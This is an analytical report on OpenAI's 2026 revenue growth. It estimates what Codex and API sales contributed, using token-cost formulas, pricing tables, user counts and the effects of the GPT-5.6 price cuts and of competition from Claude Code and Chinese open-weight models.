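Codex works through a whole programming task, such as fixing a bug, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. Codex reads the relevant files, edits the code and runs tests, and if a test fails, it tries again.

Every step uses tokens, and later steps use more than earlier ones. The model keeps no memory between steps, so the software has to send it the history of the job each time. OpenAI charges much less for text that the model has recently read, which it calls cached input, and most for text that the model writes. OpenAI's rate card for business customers gives the formula:

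credits = (input tokens × input rate + cached tokens × cached rate + output tokens × output rate) / 1,000,000

The example below uses invented but realistic numbers for a job of 30 steps.

1. Codex starts by reading 20,000 tokens of code and instructions.
2. Each of the other 29 steps adds 2,000 tokens of new material, which brings new input to 78,000 tokens.
3. At each of those steps, the model also rereads everything that came before. The rereading adds up to about 1.39 million tokens.
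4. The model writes 500 tokens per step, or 15,000 in total.

The cost depends heavily on the model. The June rates in the table come from *How Much Does Codex Cost?* (2026), a blog post, and the others come from OpenAI's rate card as it stood on 1 December. The dollar amounts use 4 cents per credit, the value that the software companies CloudZero and Morph both give.

| Model | Input rate | Cached rate | Output rate | Cost of the job (calculated) |
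|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, June rates | 125 | 12.5 | 750 | 38 credits, or $1.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, promotional rates | 100 | 10 | 500 | 29 credits, or $1.17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, December rates | 50 | 2.5 | 250 | 11 credits, or $0.45 |

A developer who gives Codex 15 such jobs a day, 21 days a month, would use about 3,500 credits a month at the December rates, or $140. That is seven times the price of a Business seat and in the middle of OpenAI's range for the average developer. The seat's allowance may cover part of this.

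A Codex job doesn't always cost more than a chat message. Enterprise customers on credit-based contracts pay 10 credits for a message to GPT-6.2 Sol, almost as much as for the Codex job above. But they can use the faster Instant model for chat without limit, and the price of a message is fixed however long the answer is. The price of a Codex job rises with the amount of work, and a user can run several jobs at once.

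The best data on how many more tokens agent users consume than chatbot users come from OpenAI. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, compared Codex with ChatGPT over the four weeks to 11 June. Among people on Business and Enterprise plans, 17.3% used Codex, and it produced 63.3% of the group's output tokens. The average Codex user therefore generated about ten times as many tokens in Codex as the average user did in ChatGPT. Among people on personal plans, fewer than 1% used Codex, but it produced 16.5% of the tokens, so the ratio was at least 20 to 1.

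Codex users were also handing over longer jobs. In December 2025, 2.1% of users on personal plans sent at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more. In May 2026, 25.6% did. An AI model estimated these times from the text of the requests, so they are approximate.

### How Codex earns money

OpenAI sells Codex in at least six ways, which span its consumer and business categories. The last column of the table is partly inferred, because OpenAI hasn't said how it classifies each payment.

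| Route | What the customer pays for Codex | Probably counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Included in a personal plan | Nothing beyond the plan's price | Consumer |
| Upgrade to a Pro plan | The difference in price, $80 or $180 a month above Plus | Consumer |
| Credits on a personal plan | A charge for use beyond the plan's limits | Consumer |
| Standard business seat | The seat price, then credits beyond its allowance | Enterprise |
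| Codex-only business seat | No seat fee; credits from the first use | Enterprise |
| API key | The API price of every token | Enterprise |

The Codex-only seat is useful for a company that wants the agent for a few engineers without buying them ChatGPT. *The Complete Codex CLI Pricing Guide* (2026) lists it at $0 a month with no usage limits. The API route suits automated jobs, such as checking every change to a program overnight. It has no plan-based usage limits, but in May its users had to wait longer for some new models and couldn't use the cloud features, according to OpenAI's *Codex Pricing*.

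On personal plans, usage limits turn heavier use into revenue. In May a Plus subscriber could send between 15 and 80 messages to GPT-5.5 in Codex every five hours, depending on job size. The normal allowance was 80 to 400 on the $100 Pro tier and 300 to 1,600 on the $200 tier. Subscribers can buy credits to go beyond these limits and can also use them for ChatGPT Work, as on business plans, according to OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)*.

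These arrangements make "Codex revenue" hard to define. Suppose a freelance programmer moves from the $20 Plus tier to the $100 tier because of Codex and then spends $30 a month on credits. OpenAI's consumer revenue rises by $110 a month. Codex revenue could be $30 if OpenAI counts only metered use, $110 if it adds the upgrade, or $130 if it counts everything a Codex user pays. All three amounts are already part of consumer revenue.

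On 2 April, OpenAI began replacing Codex's average prices per message with token-based charges for Plus, Pro, Business and new Enterprise customers. It extended the change to existing Enterprise customers on 23 April. The cost of a job was then proportional to the tokens it used. The change came too late to affect first-quarter revenue, but it was in place for nearly all customers before the summer.

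### Users from late 2025 to autumn 2026

Codex had a small user base in 2025. OpenAI said in April 2026 that use had grown tenfold since the previous August, according to the digital agency Digital Applied (2026). Codex had 4 million weekly users that April, which implies about 400,000 in August 2025.

| Date | Weekly users | Products counted | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | About 600,000 | Codex | Digital Applied |
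| Early April 2026 | 3 million | Codex | Neowin |
| Two weeks later | 4 million | Codex | Neowin |
| 2 June 2026 | More than 5 million | Codex | OpenAI |
| 21 July 2026 | 10 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | The Next Web |
| About 21 August 2026 | 20 million | Probably both | 虎嗅网 |
| Mid-October 2026 | More than 40 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | 机器之心 |

The April figures are from Neowin's *OpenAI's Codex hits 4 million weekly active users*. The June figure is from OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), which also reports that about 20% of users were knowledge workers, a group growing more than three times as fast as developers.

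The August figure is harder to interpret because sources differ on what it counts. The head of Codex wrote on X that Codex had 20 million active users, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), but internal figures that CNBC obtained gave about 20 million for OpenAI's coding and work agents together. The combined count had been 10 million a month earlier, so both figures probably refer to the combined count. By October, when 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026) gave a total of 40 million, the count clearly covered both products.

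Changes to access explain part of the growth. OpenAI opened Codex to Free and Go users around the time it released a Mac app in February. It also gave both Pro tiers extra Codex use until the end of May. Morph reports that OpenAI restored the five-hour limit for Plus subscribers on 25 August, so they evidently had no such limit for part of the summer. These offers attract users and encourage heavy use, but while they last, fewer people need to upgrade or buy credits.

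Almost all of these numbers come from OpenAI. Constantin (2026) makes that point about the study by Johnston and colleagues in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*. Four of the study's six authors are OpenAI employees, the other two worked on it as paid contractors, and Friar was among those who reviewed the paper before its release.

TickerTrends, an outside data-tracking platform, estimated that Codex grew 20.8% in the four weeks to 10 August, while OpenAI's count of agent users doubled between 21 July and about 21 August. The periods differ by more than a week, and TickerTrends may measure something other than weekly users. But much of the gap could come from people who tried ChatGPT Work in the merged desktop app and never used the coding tool.

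Codex's command-line version was also downloaded about 15.7 million times a week in August, according to the tracking site Amplifying (2026). The site's account of a brief spike in early May implies that downloads were normally between 3 million and 6.5 million a week then. Automated systems make many of these downloads, often repeatedly, so the increase suggests wider use in software projects but can't be used to count users.

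### What Codex earned

The January figure of just over $1 billion in annualised revenue comes from AllMind's *Inside OpenAI's Race to Catch Up to Claude Code*, a summary of a WIRED article. Sacra's *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle* (2026) gives the same amount. Neither summary makes clear whether the figure includes Codex users' subscriptions.

In January, Codex had between 600,000 and 1 million weekly users and brought in $83 to $139 per user per month. The higher user figure comes from Johnston and colleagues, who found that use grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June. At the same revenue per user, 20 million users in August would have brought in $20 billion to $33 billion a year, more than OpenAI had added from all its products since December. Codex's revenue must therefore have grown much more slowly than its user count, as free users and people who needed only light help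 joined.

The Information's May article *OpenAI Generated Nearly $6 Billion in Revenue in First Quarter* credited Codex with lifting revenue that quarter. A rough calculation shows that this is plausible. If Codex's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion in January to $2 billion by March, it brought in about $370 million over the quarter. That is only 6% of OpenAI's $5.7 billion in revenue for the quarter, but total revenue had risen by only about $400 million from the previous quarter, so Codex could have supplied a large part of the increase.

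The estimates of business revenue put a rough ceiling on Codex's contribution to revenue growth as of August. After new seats, $7 billion to $10 billion of the business increase is left for usage charges of every kind, including ChatGPT Work and API sales unrelated to Codex. To supply half of the total increase of $18.6 billion, Codex would have needed $9.3 billion, which is nearly all of those charges even at the top of the range. Some companies bought seats for Codex and some individuals upgraded for it, and that revenue would count toward the $9.3 billion, but Codex could have reached half only if the API had grown very little.

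At $150 per person per month, it would take about 5 million paying customers to produce $9.3 billion a year. That is a quarter of all the agent users OpenAI reported in late August, who included people on free plans and many who had only just started. If a tenth of those users paid that much, they would bring in $3.6 billion a year. Codex plausibly contributed several billion dollars, and no public evidence supports a narrower estimate.

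### Whether Codex was the main driver

Bloomberg's sources put coding software first among the causes they gave, and Friar and Taylor named Codex as one of three products behind July's growth. Their account fits the order of events. OpenAI had moved nearly all its customers to token-based charges by late April, Codex was generating most of business customers' tokens by June, and business revenue jumped in July, the month a better model came out on the 9th. Ramp's card data also suggest that the added revenue came mainly from existing customers, which is consistent with their engineers starting to use an agent heavily.

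Business revenue was still growing faster than total revenue in August. By about 20 August, OpenAI's enterprise run rate had grown around 50% since the start of the quarter, against 35% for the company as a whole, according to CNBC figures that 虎嗅网 cites. If businesses supplied half of revenue by then, they accounted for 64% of the growth since June, less than the three quarters that OpenAI's quarterly results suggest.

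Anthropic's Claude Code also shows that a coding agent can produce this much growth. Its annualised revenue rose from about $2.5 billion in February to more than $14 billion in June, according to 虎嗅网. That increase of over $11 billion is as much as OpenAI's whole enterprise business added between December and August.

The spring results are the main problem for this explanation. Codex's weekly users rose from 3 million in early April to more than 5 million by June, yet OpenAI's revenue grew only 18% in the second quarter, and business revenue grew no faster than consumer revenue. If Codex had already been a large source of revenue, business revenue should have grown faster. Promotions and light users may have delayed the effect on revenue, but GPT-5.6 may also have mattered more than Codex itself. A stronger model increases API sales and ChatGPT Work use as well as making Codex more useful.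 The Information's source for the third quarter credited newer models and enterprise products in general.

The number of agent users doubled between late August and mid-October, while OpenAI's run rate rose by only about a quarter, which further weakens the link between users and revenue.

Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026) described OpenAI's June report on Codex as an attempt to win back attention from Anthropic, and expected more competing claims as both companies approached their listings. Constellation also said the report matched what it was hearing informally, that many people were using Codex and its audience was widening. The growth in use was real, but the claim that it was driving revenue was aimed in good part at investors.

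Codex and consumer subscriptions are the two most likely sources of the largest share of revenue growth over the whole period. Subscriptions, mainly to Plus, added roughly $4 billion to $6 billion, which is within the range of what Codex could have added. The case for Codex is much stronger for the six weeks after the end of June, because business usage grew quickly and new seats can explain little of that growth.

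### Whether customers left Claude Code because of cost

In the remarks Quartz reported, Taylor gave no numbers to support his claim that high bills were driving heavy users away from Claude Code. Some outside evidence supports him, though the clearest comes from later in the year. Forlini cites an October report by The Information that software engineers were increasingly using OpenAI's models after price cuts made them among the cheapest on the market. Anthropic responded with lower prices and promotional discounts. It would have had less reason to do so if customers didn't care about cost.

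The example job cost 71% less on GPT-6.2 Sol in December than on GPT-5.5 in June. But for individuals, OpenAI's $100 plan cost the same as Anthropic's, so a subscriber who switched saved money only if the plan allowed more work. Taylor's remark applies better to companies and developers who pay by the token, since only they can run up very large bills.

Claude Code's growth slowed. TickerTrends estimated that it grew 5.2% in the four weeks to 10 August, a quarter of Codex's rate. But at that pace it would nearly double in a year, so it was still gaining customers or usage overall. 虎嗅网 gives a different reason for the slowdown, that Anthropic had already won most of the developers who were easy to convert. Codex was also growing from a smaller base, at least in revenue, so its higher growth rate doesn't show that it was adding more than Claude Code in absolute terms.

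Codex had begun to catch up with Claude Code before the complaints about bills. According to AllMind, its usage rose from about 5% of Claude Code's in September 2025 to about 40% in January 2026, while OpenAI was releasing stronger models. Claude Code then widened its lead again between February and June. Developers evidently moved in both directions because of quality and new features, and cost was at most one reason among several.

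Anthropic's accounts also rule out a mass departure. Forlini calculates from its filing that revenue was about $16.9 billion in the third quarter, up 47% from the second. OpenAI's revenue grew by almost the same percentage. Anthropic's growth had slowed sharply from 144% in the previous quarter, but its quarterly revenue still rose by about $5.4 billion, compared with $3.3 billion for OpenAI.

Customers switching from Claude Code can explain only part of OpenAI's summer growth. If customers had moved a tenth of their June spending on Claude Code to Codex, OpenAI would have gained $1.4 billion a year, about a seventh of the increase in its run rate between the end of June and mid-August. Customers who switched to save money would have spent less than before, and many developers could have kept both tools and used whichever was cheaper for a given job.

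## API sales: usage, new models and price cuts

API sales probably added at least $1 billion, and possibly as much as $10 billion, to OpenAI's run rate between the end of 2025 and mid-August 2026. The range is wide because OpenAI counts API sales as enterprise revenue and hasn't published a separate total. The price cuts of 30 July came too late to explain July's growth, but the GPT-5.6 models released that month may well have contributed to it.

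### How an API bill is made up

A customer's monthly bill is the sum of a few charges:

API bill = new input tokens × input price + cached tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price + tool fees

Cached tokens, the text that a model has recently read, cost a tenth as much as new input. Output tokens cost five or six times as much as new input.

The example below uses OpenAI's late-August price list. An imaginary software company uses GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle model of the GPT-5.6 family, to answer 500,000 customer questions a month.

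1. Every request opens with the same 4,000 tokens of instructions and product information. That is 2 billion cached tokens a month, which cost $400 at $0.20 per million.
2. Each question, with the customer's history, adds 2,000 new tokens. That is 1 billion tokens, which cost $2,000 at $2 per million.
3. Each answer is 500 tokens long. That is 250 million tokens, which cost $3,000 at $12 per million.
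4. The bill is $5,400, which adds $64,800 to OpenAI's run rate.

The answers make up 8% of the tokens but 56% of the bill. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the input price to store text in the cache, but that adds only about $14 a month here, even if the company stores the instructions again every half hour. Tools can add more. For example, searching the company's files for every answer, at $2.50 per thousand searches, would raise the bill by $1,250.

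OpenAI also prices tokens by speed, charging half price for work that can wait and double for its Fast mode.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

No public figure gives OpenAI's total API revenue for any date between late 2025 and August 2026. The available figures cover volume or growth.

| Date | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 6 billion tokens a minute | All API use |
| January 2026 | More than $1 billion of annualised revenue added in a month | API revenue growth |
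| March 2026 | About 5 trillion tokens a day | GPT-5.4 in its first week |
| 31 March 2026 | More than 15 billion tokens a minute | All API use |
| About 1 May 2026 | Growth more than twice as fast as after any earlier release | API revenue after GPT-5.5 came out, with no dollar amount |
| June to August 2026 | None found | |

The October figure, from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption*, was 20 times the volume of two years earlier. By OpenAI's funding announcement on 31 March, volume had reached 2.5 times the October figure. The GPT-5.4 figure is less reliable because it comes from *GPT-5.4 API ramps explosively* by AI Launch Radar, a news aggregator. It equals 3.5 billion tokens a minute, or less than a quarter of all API use at the end of March.

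Only the January figure is in dollars. Altman wrote on X that the API alone had raised OpenAI's annualised revenue by over $1 billion within a month. Briefly's *OpenAI is making more than $1 billion a month* quotes the post, but its headline is wrong, because an extra $1 billion a year is about $83 million a month. The Decoder's *OpenAI's API business grew by $1 billion ARR last month* notes that the API's share of OpenAI's total revenue remained unknown.

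That pace can't have lasted through the spring. At $1 billion a month, the API alone would have added $6 billion by the end of June, but total business revenue probably rose by about $3.5 billion.

The May figure also needs care, because API revenue could have jumped without any increase in use. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, double the price of GPT-5.4, according to Doolpa's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 With State-of-the-Art Agentic Coding* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*, a page for developers, confirms the input prices of both models. A customer who switched models and used the same number of tokens paid twice as much. According to the statement about API growth, which the financial news service Newsquawk relayed, Codex revenue had doubled in under seven days. But OpenAI's total revenue grew only 18% in the second quarter,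 so either the amounts were small or the growth soon slowed.

Altman said on 2 June that the heaviest token user at OpenAI used about 100 billion tokens a month. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) adds that he had found someone elsewhere who used even more. The OpenAI user's tokens don't count as sales, since OpenAI doesn't earn revenue from its own staff. That amount is also small compared with total use, as the API processed 100 billion tokens in less than seven minutes in March.

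In its March announcement, OpenAI cited API volume as evidence of momentum on the "enterprise side", its clearest public indication that enterprise revenue includes API sales.

The announcement also implies a rough ceiling on API revenue at the end of March. Business revenue was about $9.6 billion a year, 40% of $24 billion. Nine million business seats at $25 to $60 a month would have brought in $2.7 billion to $6.5 billion of that, leaving $3.1 billion to $6.9 billion for the API and all the credits that companies bought.

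The API was processing 15 billion tokens a minute, or 7.9 quadrillion a year. Customers paid at most 39 to 88 cents per million tokens on average, well below GPT-5.4's price of $2.50 for new input. Much of the volume must have been cached input or handled by cheaper models. Token counts are therefore a poor guide to revenue. In late August, a million tokens cost 2 cents as cached input to the cheapest GPT-5.6 model and $20 as output from the most expensive.

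Customers also buy access to OpenAI's models from cloud companies, so total spending on the models is larger than OpenAI's own API revenue. Sacra estimated that February's run rate of $25 billion would have been about $35 billion if it had included all of Azure's sales of OpenAI models. The implied $10 billion in Azure sales seems high, because the $303 million Microsoft paid OpenAI in 2025 would be only about 3% of that amount.

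### The GPT-5.6 models

OpenAI introduced three GPT-5.6 models on 26 June 2026, but at first only a small group of partners could use them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) attributes the limit to a request from the US government. Bloomberg reported that officials approved access customer by customer, according to The Next Web (2026), which called this the first time an American company had launched a leading model under a government-managed access list. OpenAI complied but objected to making this the normal process, because it kept the models from developers and businesses.

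The general release followed on 9 July, so most customers had the models for 23 days that month. The table lists prices per million tokens, input first and output second.

| Model | Intended use | At launch | From 30 July | From 21 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | The hardest work | $5 / $30 | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 |
| Terra | Everyday work | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 | $2 / $12 |
| Luna | Fast, high-volume work | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.20 / $1.20 |

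The launch prices are from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026). OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) confirms that on 30 July the price of Terra was cut by 20% and that of Luna by 80%, while the price of Sol stayed the same. The August price for Sol was a promotion that OpenAI promised to keep until at least 21 November, according to *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) by AWS, Amazon's cloud business. AWS also sells the models and matched all the cuts. Prices kept falling after that, and OpenAI later listed GPT-6 Sol, from the next generation, at $2 and $10.

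Given these launch prices, July's growth probably didn't come from charging more. Sol cost the same per token as GPT-5.5. OpenAI described Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price, so a customer who switched to it and used the same number of tokens would have halved their bill. The new models also needed fewer tokens for many jobs. Lovable, which makes app-building software, told OpenAI that GPT-5.6 took roughly 25% fewer steps than the previous model.

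All of this reduces what OpenAI earns for the same work, yet its business revenue grew 32% in July. Customers must have been using its models for much more work, or for harder work.

### What the price cuts did to revenue

After a price cut, usage has to rise by a fixed multiple to keep revenue level:

usage needed = 1 / (1 − price cut)

To keep revenue the same, usage would have to rise to 1.25 times its old level after Terra's 20% price cut (1 / 0.8) and to five times after Luna's 80% cut (1 / 0.2). Sol's August promotion cut input and output prices by different percentages, so its effect depends on the mix of input and output tokens. The table shows what the customer-service example costs on each model.

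| Model | Monthly bill at launch prices | From 30 July | From 21 August | Usage needed to restore the launch bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | $13,500 | $13,500 | $9,800 | 1.38 times |
| Terra | $6,750 | $5,400 | $5,400 | 1.25 times |
| Luna | $2,700 | $540 | $540 | 5 times |

Customers who move to a cheaper model can reduce revenue even more. At 30 July prices, the company in the example could have moved from Sol to Luna and paid $540 instead of $13,500. OpenAI would then have needed 25 times as much usage to earn the same amount. OpenAI was encouraging some of this switching by suggesting that programmers use Sol to plan a change and Luna to write and test the code.

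The lower prices applied on only two days in July, so they can't have caused that month's growth or slowed it much. They could have affected the $40 billion figure if OpenAI based its mid-August run rate on the previous four weeks, about half of which came after the cuts. Whether they raised or lowered the figure depends on how quickly customers increased their use.

The only early evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one account. Benzinga reported that analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen found usage there rose about 14-fold for Luna and about fivefold for Terra after the cuts. The analysts estimated that revenue rose 34% for Luna and 45% for Terra compared with the previous seven days.

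Those numbers are inconsistent. Fourteen times the usage at a fifth of the price should bring in 2.8 times the revenue, an increase of 180%. For Terra, five times the usage at 80% of the price should bring in four times the revenue. The usage and revenue figures may cover different periods, or the extra usage may have been mostly cheap cached input. Revenue rose in either case, but OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and are probably more sensitive to price than large companies with their own contracts. Some may also have switched from Sol, which would have reduced OpenAI's revenue from that model. The models were also only three weeks old, so their use would probably have grown without a price cut.

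张 concluded on 20 August that it was unclear whether usage would grow enough to make up for the lower prices, and warned that the cuts could squeeze OpenAI's profit margin. OpenAI attributed the cuts to greater efficiency and said that engineering work by Sol had helped lower the cost of serving the model by 20%. A saving of that size would offset Terra's price cut but not Luna's. If Luna's costs fell by 20% and its price by 80%, OpenAI would lose money on it unless serving it had previously cost less than a quarter of the old price.

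### Competition from Chinese open-weight models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Several hosting companies can sell access to the same model, which pushes down its price, and a large customer can run it on its own computers. Noqta's *OpenAI Cuts GPT-5.6 API Prices by Up to 80%* (2026) names DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 as Chinese models that undercut OpenAI on high-volume work. According to Benzinga, DoorDash and Airbnb had begun using Chinese models to control their AI bills.

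When shareholders asked about these models on 14 August, Brockman replied that people were mistaken to think open source was cheaper, The Next Web reported. He could be right if a cheaper model fails more often:

cost per completed task = cost per attempt / share of attempts that succeed

Suppose one model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, while another costs $0.40 and succeeds 25% of the time. A completed task then costs $1.25 with the first model and $1.60 with the second, before counting the time staff spend finding failures. A company that runs an open-weight model itself also has to pay for computers and engineers. But on simple work, such as sorting customer messages, both models may succeed almost every time, and the one with the lower price per attempt is then cheaper per completed task.

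OpenAI has published comparisons of cost per task, but with different competitors. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests AI models on long professional jobs in 55 fields, Luna scored 50.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 40.5%. OpenAI put Luna's cost per task at about 94% lower than Fable 5's at launch and nearly 99% lower after the price cut. Sol narrowly beat Fable 5 on a coding index run by the research firm Artificial Analysis, using less than half the output tokens at about two thirds of the cost.

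These results show that price per token can be a poor guide to the cost of finished work. However, OpenAI estimated the costs from its own simulations. The published comparisons include models from Anthropic and Google but none from China, so they don't support Brockman's claim about open-weight models.

OpenAI's pricing also suggests that it took the competition more seriously than his answer implied. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) pointed out that the cut came three weeks after launch, while price cuts often take months. The largest cut was to Luna, the model for high-volume work, where cheap rivals are strongest. Anthropic was also competing on price. According to Benzinga, it cancelled a planned price increase for Sonnet 5 and launched Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5.

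### Separating the API from business plans

The $7 billion to $10 billion of business growth that new seats can't explain came from API sales and from credits that companies bought on their ChatGPT plans. No published figure separates the two. If a company switches its Codex work from credits to the API, API revenue rises even if the company's total usage hasn't grown. The July price cuts don't help separate API sales from credits either, because OpenAI lowered the credit charges for Terra and Luna at the same time.

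Altman's January figure suggests that the API added at least about $1 billion to OpenAI's revenue, provided it didn't later lose that gain. It added at most $10 billion, which would mean that companies' spending on credits barely grew. The API therefore supplied between about a twentieth and about half of OpenAI's total increase.

For the API to have added $10 billion since December, the top of that range, it must have been bringing in at least that much in August. That is 45% more than the most it can have earned at the end of March. This growth is possible because API volume had grown 2.5 times in the six months to March, and GPT-5.5 then doubled the price of OpenAI's main model. A newer token count would help test this, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published one between March and August.
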